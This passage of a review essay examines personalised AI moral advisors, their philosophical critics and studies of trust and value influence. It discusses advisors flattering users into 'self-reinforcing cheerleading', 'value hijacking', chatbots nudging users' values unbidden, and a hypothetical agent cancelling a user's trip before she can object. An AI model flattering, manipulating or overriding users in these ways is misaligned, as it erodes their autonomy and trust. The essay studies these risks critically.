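The best argument for this method is that people already criticise one another's moral judgments as ignorant, confused or biased, so software that corrects these faults does not impose a standard its users reject. But the software must distinguish errors from values. A surgeon who gives heavy drinkers lower priority may be prejudiced or may have a considered view about responsibility, and most people in the surveys thought that alcohol abuse should affect priority. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit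 that confusion can be hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. If researchers let the majority decide what counts as a bias, they correct dissenters by other people's standards.

This method resembles the 2018 proposal and also draws on Firth's ideal observer, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not cite Giubilini and Savulescu. Later writers, including O'Neill and colleagues, list the two proposals together, which could make them look more closely related than they are.

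### Values that conflict and shift

Liu and colleagues, psychologists and philosophers at the University of Edinburgh, doubt that people have stable standards for an advisor to find. Their criticism of the 2018 proposal draws on research describing two systems behind human decisions. One attaches learned values directly to actions, and the other estimates the value of the actions' outcomes. Each system's influence varies with time, experience, goals and the difficulty of the task, so people can judge very similar cases differently. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are never free enough of bias to enter their "true" values into the advisor.

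Values also change with experience. Liu and colleagues give the example of watching a video of George Floyd's murder. Someone whose priorities changed after seeing it might act on outdated advice before thinking to update the software.

The criticism that the advisor is static is somewhat unfair, because Giubilini and Savulescu say that the software could ask users which criteria they want to apply on a specific occasion. But users' answers may depend on how the software words the question, so it would still need a way to determine which answers represent the user's own values.

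Liu and colleagues also value flexibility in moral thinking, because people have to respond to new situations. They think an advisor that could follow all these shifts in judgment might as well count as artificial general intelligence. That seems less of an obstacle now than in 2022, since language models can take in the details of a case from ordinary conversation. It is harder to know which shifts the advisor should follow. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people give less weight to causes and intentions when they blame members of another group. Few people would defend this as useful flexibility, and psychological research alone cannot determine which changes in judgment are improvements.

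Liu and colleagues also expect people to accept advice that suits their existing views and reject the rest. An advisor that learned from these reactions would increasingly give users the advice they wanted, becoming a form of "self-reinforcing cheerleading" that might make them worse. This is a serious difficulty for Giubilini and Savulescu, who want the software both to adapt to users and to challenge them.

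Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about an advisor for doctors, because medical ethics has a widely used framework of four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. An advisor built on it would take its values from the profession rather than from each user. They are still cautious, citing IBM's Watson, one of the models for Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor. Watson recommended cancer treatments by a single criterion, survival without disease, and could not take account of what individual patients valued. IBM shelved the project in 2020.

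Queloz (2025) raises similar doubts on philosophical grounds. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* contrasts questions of value with subjects such as geography, where truths fit together. If Paris is west of Prague, everyone should believe it, and it must be consistent with every other truth about the map. Queloz argues that truths about values do not fit together in this way. For example, honesty and kindness can both matter but require different answers when a friend asks for an opinion of their bad novel. If so, a language model cannot rely on consistency to work out what someone should do, and more depends on the person who has to act.

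Leuenberger (2025) concludes in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* that the personal nature of such decisions counts against personalised advisors and in favour of general ones. One reason may be that people partly decide who they want to be when they decide what to do. Software that predicts the answer from their past values would take over that part of the decision, while a general advisor could set out the considerations and leave the decision open.

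In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz replied that the lack of a system among values does count against personalisation, but that it limits general advisors too. Without such a system, there may be no ranking of values that a general advisor could recommend to everyone.

These arguments complicate Giubilini and Savulescu's appeal to value pluralism, which concerns disagreement between people. Both Queloz and Liu et al. are also concerned with conflicts among one person's values. These conflicts are a problem for any advisor that ranks the options, whoever supplied its values. An advisor could avoid the problem by showing which option each value favours without calculating an overall score, but this would leave the user with the hardest part of the decision.

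### Whether people trust the advice

An advisor can correct people only if they take its advice seriously. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. The two largest, with 1,008 and 1,030 participants, compared human and AI advisors that gave the same advice. In one dilemma, a character must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing the people hiding in a cellar. The advisor either appealed to the greater good or said that killing is wrong even if it has good consequences.

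The table shows the standardised effect of having a human advisor instead of an AI. A positive number means a higher rating for the human. Myers and Everett regard 0.3 as a small to medium effect, and all six effects are statistically significant.

| Rating | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the advisor | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Willingness to trust the advisor on other issues | 0.25 | 0.29 |
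| Blame for someone who follows the advice | −0.22 | −0.11 |

People also distrusted utilitarian advisors, whether human or AI. In the second study, participants trusted non-utilitarian advisors more, with a standardised effect of 0.42. Some of the study's dilemmas were about helping, such as whether to give money to a malaria charity abroad or help pay for a guide dog for a child at a local school. Only 22% of answers to these dilemmas favoured the utilitarian option. When Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, the distrust of utilitarian advisors disappeared in the helping dilemmas. It remained when advisors endorsed killing, and was stronger towards humans than towards AI.

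This is mildly encouraging for Giubilini and Savulescu. Their example of surprising advice, the large donation to charity, is also about helping strangers. If people distrust such advice mainly because they disagree with it, they may trust it more when it follows from principles they hold. But agreement did not remove the distrust of AI. Participants who agreed with an adviser also expected to agree with it less often in future if it was an AI than if it was a human.

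In the last study, 377 people compared four advisors without being told which were human, and 48.5% picked the one that always gave utilitarian advice as the most likely to be an AI. So an AI that tried to persuade people of utilitarian views would confirm what many already expect of AI.

Myers and Everett cite the 2018 paper as an argument for personalised advisors, but they think such advisors are increasingly at odds with how developers would and should build artificial advisors. They think much of the appeal of an artificial advisor is that it could give impartial advice based on moral principles and not simply repeat what users already think. But the advisor proposed in the 2018 paper would not simply repeat users' views either, since its advice can surprise them.

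Other evidence suggests the distrust is not universal. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. They asked 187 people, including a panel of scholars and clergy, to compare the columnist's advice with that of the language model GPT-4. Participants found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. The two studies' results may differ partly because Myers and Everett's participants saw only a verdict and a brief appeal to principle.

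### Who may correct a user

Suppose the transplant surgeon regularly passes over patients who used to drink heavily. O'Neill and colleagues would count a change in this habit as an improvement only if the habit conflicts with his own values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would ask whether he would still do it if he were well informed, clear-headed and unbiased. Even if he would, an advisor that aimed at correct values might tell him that it was unfair. These are different ideas of improvement, so better predictions of the surgeon's judgments cannot settle which is right.

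Holding a surgeon to his own values, overruling him, and changing what he believes require different kinds of authority. A surgeon who asks for help in living up to his own standards has agreed to be corrected by them. A hospital can overrule him without his agreement because it is responsible for treating patients fairly. That responsibility does not entitle a panel of experts or a software company to change his beliefs. Volkman and Gabriels object to treating AI as an oracle that delivers the right answers, and think proposals for moral enhancement should build on the discussions through which people already improve one another's moral views. Such discussions can include the patients, who are affected by the surgeon's values but have no say in what he enters into his advisor.

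## Personalised language models and alignment with individual users

By 2024 both inventors of the artificial moral advisor had accepted the criticism that it treats a person's morality as static. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which Savulescu co-wrote, makes this criticism of existing designs, including the 2018 one. Users of the 2018 advisor could change their settings, but the software would not detect by itself that their values had shifted. The 2024 paper cites Liu and colleagues on this point, so their criticism helped to reshape the proposal.

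### How iSAGE would work

The new proposal starts from the view that people learn what they value partly by looking inward and partly by noticing what they do, and that a close friend may notice the pattern in their behaviour before they do. Giubilini and colleagues want a personalised language model, iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"), to provide this outside view.

The user first chooses material about themselves. This could include written reflections on ethics, social media posts, questionnaire answers, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas, speech recordings and records of behaviour such as the links they click on. Training an existing language model further on this material, known as fine-tuning, then adapts the model to the user.

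When the user asks for advice, iSAGE infers from this history which values the person has been acting on. It might reply that someone who made the user's past choices values two things above a third, and so would probably choose one option over another. It would also state its confidence and the factors it relied on, so that the user can see where they disagree with it. The 2018 paper did not require such an explanation. With access to calendars, email or fitness trackers, iSAGE could keep its profile of the user up to date, and it might forecast how their values will change. It could also consult a model trained on the work of a philosopher the user admires.

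Giubilini and colleagues give the example of Alex, who values family and loyalty and calls her parents every week. She starts a new job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting them less often, and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also shows her that career and success have come to outweigh family and loyalty among her values over the past year, and she can decide whether she wants that.

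In the example, Alex's employer sets her hours, so her calendar may show what the job demands and nothing about what she values. A friend who knew about the job would probably realise this. Software that infers values from behaviour needs some way to tell a preference from a constraint, and Giubilini and colleagues do not describe one. They also do not say whether the moral filters proposed in 2018 would apply to iSAGE, although a user's history can include cruel behaviour.

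They criticise the Socratic assistant for relying on introspection, and suspect that its standards are less neutral than they look. Its emphasis on logical rigour may favour cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are true or false, and leave too little room for emotion. That objection is fairly weak, because people who think moral judgments express attitudes can still want their attitudes to be consistent.

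On feasibility, Giubilini and colleagues cite a study in which language models' high-confidence predictions of users' preferences, based on short profiles, were over 80% accurate, but they acknowledge that nobody had tested such abilities in personal moral guidance. They do not know which kinds of data best capture moral values, or how users would react. An environmentalist who learns how far they fall short of their ideals might give up on the cause. Other users might come to doubt their ability to describe themselves, or act as the model predicted because of the prediction.

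### A change of mind or an excuse

An advisor that adapts to a user's changing values has to determine which changes are real. Lang (2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. The advisor can "drop anchor" and hold users to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever values they express now.

Lang's advisor would keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and give advice that narrows the gap. Suppose the second model describes the user as wanting to be a vegetarian, and the user asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has served. The advisor appeals to that ambition, but the user denies having it. The advisor may have misread the user from the start, or the user may have changed their mind. The user may also still hold the value but deny it because they find it hard to live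 by.

Lang finds the same difficulty in the 2018 paper's example of the utilitarian who adopts a milder view after the advisor recommends a large donation. Lang agrees that this can be a genuine change of mind, but points out that someone who still believes in the larger duty and wants to escape it might say the same thing. The 2018 software would store the new criterion in both cases. This is a gap in the argument from surprising advice, which assumes that users revise their principles in good faith.

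Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user give reasons and can challenge each other's. The advisor might ask the utilitarian whether other beliefs once seemed too demanding and what makes this one different. It asks for more explanation when a change is more abrupt, significant and poorly explained. If the evidence remains unclear, it leaves its models as they are. It cannot veto a decision. Users only have to show that their values have changed, which is easier than showing that the new values are better. Even so, the method favours the earlier self, because users have to explain a change in their values but not the values they started with. Someone leaving a strict religion, for example, would have to explain their doubts to the advisor.

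Co-reasoning should also protect users from "value hijacking", in which the advisor's influence displaces their own values. Lang admits that people may trust software that seems to know them better than they know themselves, accept a false claim about their values and then come to hold the values it described. Lang therefore suggests that an advisor keep to plain text and factual claims unless the user prefers something else.

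### Who else has power over the advisor

Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that reasoning together does not make the two sides equally powerful. The commentary draws on the liberalism of fear, the philosopher Judith Shklar's view that liberal societies should prevent the worst evils before they pursue the greatest good. Queloz's concern is domination, since a company or a state could use personal advisors to manipulate the people who confide in them. Personalisation can also entrench injustice by presenting it as a matter of self-improvement, as when an underpaid worker might be given a plan for becoming more resilient. Queloz argues that preventing domination should take priority, that the public should be able to contest the norms advisors follow, and that some civic burdens should not be personalised.

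Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that a properly built advisor would take in data only from its user, so third parties could influence it only through the basic assumptions it needs to work, such as a theory of how values change. Developers could disclose those assumptions. Lang treats making companies comply as a separate and difficult problem.

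Queloz also worries about an advisor that can cite 132 earlier occasions on which the user felt differently. Lang accepts that this would be hard to resist, and thinks it should be, just as it would be if 30 friends and relatives said the same or if the user found the pattern in their own diary. Lang thinks the advisor's political role depends entirely on the user, since someone with political aims could use it to pursue them. Lang accepts that preventing domination takes priority and supports public contestability, with reservations about how far democratic control should go. But Lang thinks an advisor that pushed civic beliefs on its users would no longer be personalised.

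The answer about third parties overlooks the underlying language model. Lang's first paper notes that commercial models carry values from their training, and restricting later data to the user does not remove them. The comparison with friends is also too generous to the advisor. Friends can take into account why someone behaved as they did, but a record of 132 late evenings at the office may show only that Alex's manager kept asking her to stay. If so, an advisor that tells her she has come to value her career more presents a fact about her workplace as a fact about her character, the kind of mistake Queloz warns of.

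### The link to alignment

Later works connect the artificial moral advisor to AI alignment, though the 2018 paper does not present it as a contribution to that field. Giubilini and colleagues cite research on aligning models with human values, "both generally and individually", as evidence that something like iSAGE is possible. Lang asks how an advisor should treat a user who disowns its picture of them, calls this an "alignment puzzle", and works through it with the 2018 example.

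In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, again including Savulescu, ask which norms from human relationships should apply when an AI system acts as a tutor, friend or assistant. They cite the 2018 and 2024 papers, on the AI "moral guide or 'guru'", as examples of research that considers one role at a time. The citation shows that the advisor has become a recognised role for AI, but it does not connect the advisor to alignment.

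People also use the word "alignment" for different tasks, which can obscure the differences between them. A system can advise people according to their values, learn those values through training, or act on them. The table extends the example of Alex to all three tasks.

| Task | What the system might do for Alex | If it has her values wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Suggest a video call with her parents | She can ignore the suggestion |
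| Training | Adjust itself to a year of her emails and calendar entries | The error affects many later answers, and she may not notice it |
| Acting | Decline a work trip and book a visit home | The trip may be gone before she can object |

The 2018 advisor only gives advice, and iSAGE adds training to improve its advice. An agent that acts for its user needs a more accurate model of their values than an advisor does, because nobody checks each decision. Giving good advice is therefore weak evidence that a system can safely act on someone's behalf.

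Commercial chatbots already combine personal settings with limits that users cannot change. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) mention two such settings in *Tailored to you*, a paper from the developer Google DeepMind: "personal context" in Gemini and "custom instructions" in ChatGPT. They also set such a limit in their own experiment. When the model made conversations too emotional in a pilot, they changed its instructions for everyone, regardless of what information it had about each person. Lang suggests that developers of personal advisors could exclude repugnant values, and compares this to ChatGPT's refusal to help with murder.

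The arrangement resembles Giubilini and Savulescu's idea of applying a user's values within moral filters, but this is only a parallel, since neither passage mentions the filters. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted moral experts to help set the limits, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers set theirs themselves. The filters would also restrict which values a user may enter, while a refusal to help with murder restricts only what the chatbot will do.

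### The echo-chamber charge

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, contrast the 2018 advisor with alignment. They think current alignment methods are not enough to produce a good moral assistant (their term for an advisor), which must also reason openly about conflicts between values, including values it did not acquire in training.

They object that an advisor working from the user's own principles may become "a mere echo chamber". If it only helps people follow principles they already accept, it can hardly improve those principles, and some of them may be bad. They also apply this objection to iSAGE, since it obtains the user's principles indirectly. The 2018 advisor can give advice that surprises the user, which partly answers the objection, though not in the case of a consistent egoist. iSAGE may be more vulnerable to this objection, because a model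 that learns from past conduct can treat a bad habit as a value.

Galatolo and colleagues propose that the assistant should instead take a set of abstract values from "the relevant moral authorities" of the population it serves. When the user describes a dilemma, the assistant lists the possible actions and their consequences, then turns each value into a precept that states what the value requires in that situation. It scores each consequence against each precept, giving 1 if the consequence satisfies the precept and 0 if it contradicts it. In one of their examples, a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for help to die. The value is sanctity and the precept is to uphold the sanctity of life, so helping the patient scores 0.

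The framework does not weigh values against each other, so the user still makes the final decision. But it avoids the echo chamber by not taking its values from the user, and the 2018 advisor was distinctive because it did. It also revives the question of who counts as a moral authority.

Galatolo and colleagues then tested 18 openly available language models. They used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to generate dilemmas with good and bad reasoning about them. Raters from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education then rated the reasoning. In one part of the test, the models rated the same reasoning, and the researchers compared their ratings with the human ones. In the other, the models wrote their own reasoning, and a small language model trained on the human ratings scored it.

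Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters had the highest overall score, 62.19, and a Llama model with one billion had the lowest, 24.53. Models were better at applying a precept than at deriving one from a value. The best model wrote acceptable reasoning 98% of the time when applying precepts and 80% when deriving them. These percentages are rough because the model that scored the reasoning was right only 75% of the time when the researchers checked it. The researchers also left out closed models and models trained to reason at length, so the results are weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026. Every model worked from the same set of values, taken from Moral Foundations Theory, so the test cannot show whether a model could advise an individual by that person's own values.

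### Evidence from 2026

Kim and Ahn's advisor is not personalised either. It works through a dilemma in up to 20 steps, starting with a first intuition, then considering objections and alternatives, and ending with a justified judgment. It looks up ethical principles in sources such as encyclopedias of philosophy. Kim and Ahn compared four configurations on 20 dilemmas, with 500 runs each. Five language models scored the advice from 1 to 5.

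| Configuration | Consistency | Justification | Fit with ethical principles | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, undivided procedure | 4.68 | 4.63 | 4.11 | 56.1 |
| One model in several roles | 4.63 | 4.66 | 4.08 | 72.5 |
| Five models | 4.75 | 4.79 | 4.21 | 119.1 |
| Five models with reference material and past cases | 4.81 | 4.83 | 4.24 | 207.3 |

Consulting several models significantly improved scores, but dividing the work among roles did not significantly improve any of them. The gains are small, and the advice was graded only by the models that produced it. Models may be lenient graders. In an earlier study of the same procedure, they rated its steps 4.25 on average, while human experts rated them 3.85. The consistency score also rates individual pieces of advice, so it does not measure how often repeated runs reached the same judgment. Giubilini and Savulescu's ideal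 of consistency requires that agreement between runs.

Akbulut and colleagues studied how personalisation affects people who receive advice. For five days, 992 participants talked with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day about relationship topics such as setting boundaries. One group used a model with access to their earlier sessions, another used a model with a summary of a long questionnaire about them, and a control group used a model with no information about them.

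Participants felt closer to the model with each session, but personalisation made no difference to this. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the model's advice than the control group (standardised effects of −0.35 for the memory group and −0.41 for the questionnaire group). Willingness rose in every group over the week, fastest in the questionnaire group. Personalisation did not lead participants to accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

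This is some evidence against the fear that people will defer to an advisor because it knows them. It is limited because the study lasted only five days and the models adapted to personal facts and past conversations, with no system for inferring values. Repeated use may matter more than personalisation. After the study, the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had before it. The questionnaire group did not show this decline.

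A further experiment raises a problem for any advisor that takes the user's values as input. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 adults in the United States to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. Before writing advice on the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to help participants think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same considerations.

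After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well they matched short descriptions of people with different values. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the importance of social values, such as caring for others, from that of personal ones, such as achievement, and compared how much this difference changed in each group. Relative to the readers, people who had talked to a model moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points, a standardised effect of 0.37 to 0.51. After the third dilemma, for which nobody used AI, the gap between the groups had almost disappeared.

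An advisor could make such a passing shift last. If it discusses a dilemma with a user, asks what matters to them and stores the answer, it may record a preference that the conversation produced and that would have faded by the next task. Later advice based on this record could push the user the same way again. The risk is greatest for a system like iSAGE if it keeps learning from its own conversations. The 2018 advisor could reduce the risk by asking about values before any discussion, repeating the questions on different days and giving less weight to answers that follow a long exchange. Lang's co-reasoning would need similar precautions, because the advisor asks users about their values during a conversation that may be shifting those values.

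The effect was modest and brief, and Rahman and colleagues did not score which side participants' advice favoured, so it is unclear whether anyone recommended a different course of action. But the finding weakens Lang's reply to Queloz. Models from three companies moved people in the same direction without being instructed to, and participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far they moved. An advisor can therefore influence its user's values even if no third party feeds it data and the user notices nothing unusual. The Socratic assistant may have the same problem, since these models were also supposed to help people think and leave the decision to them.
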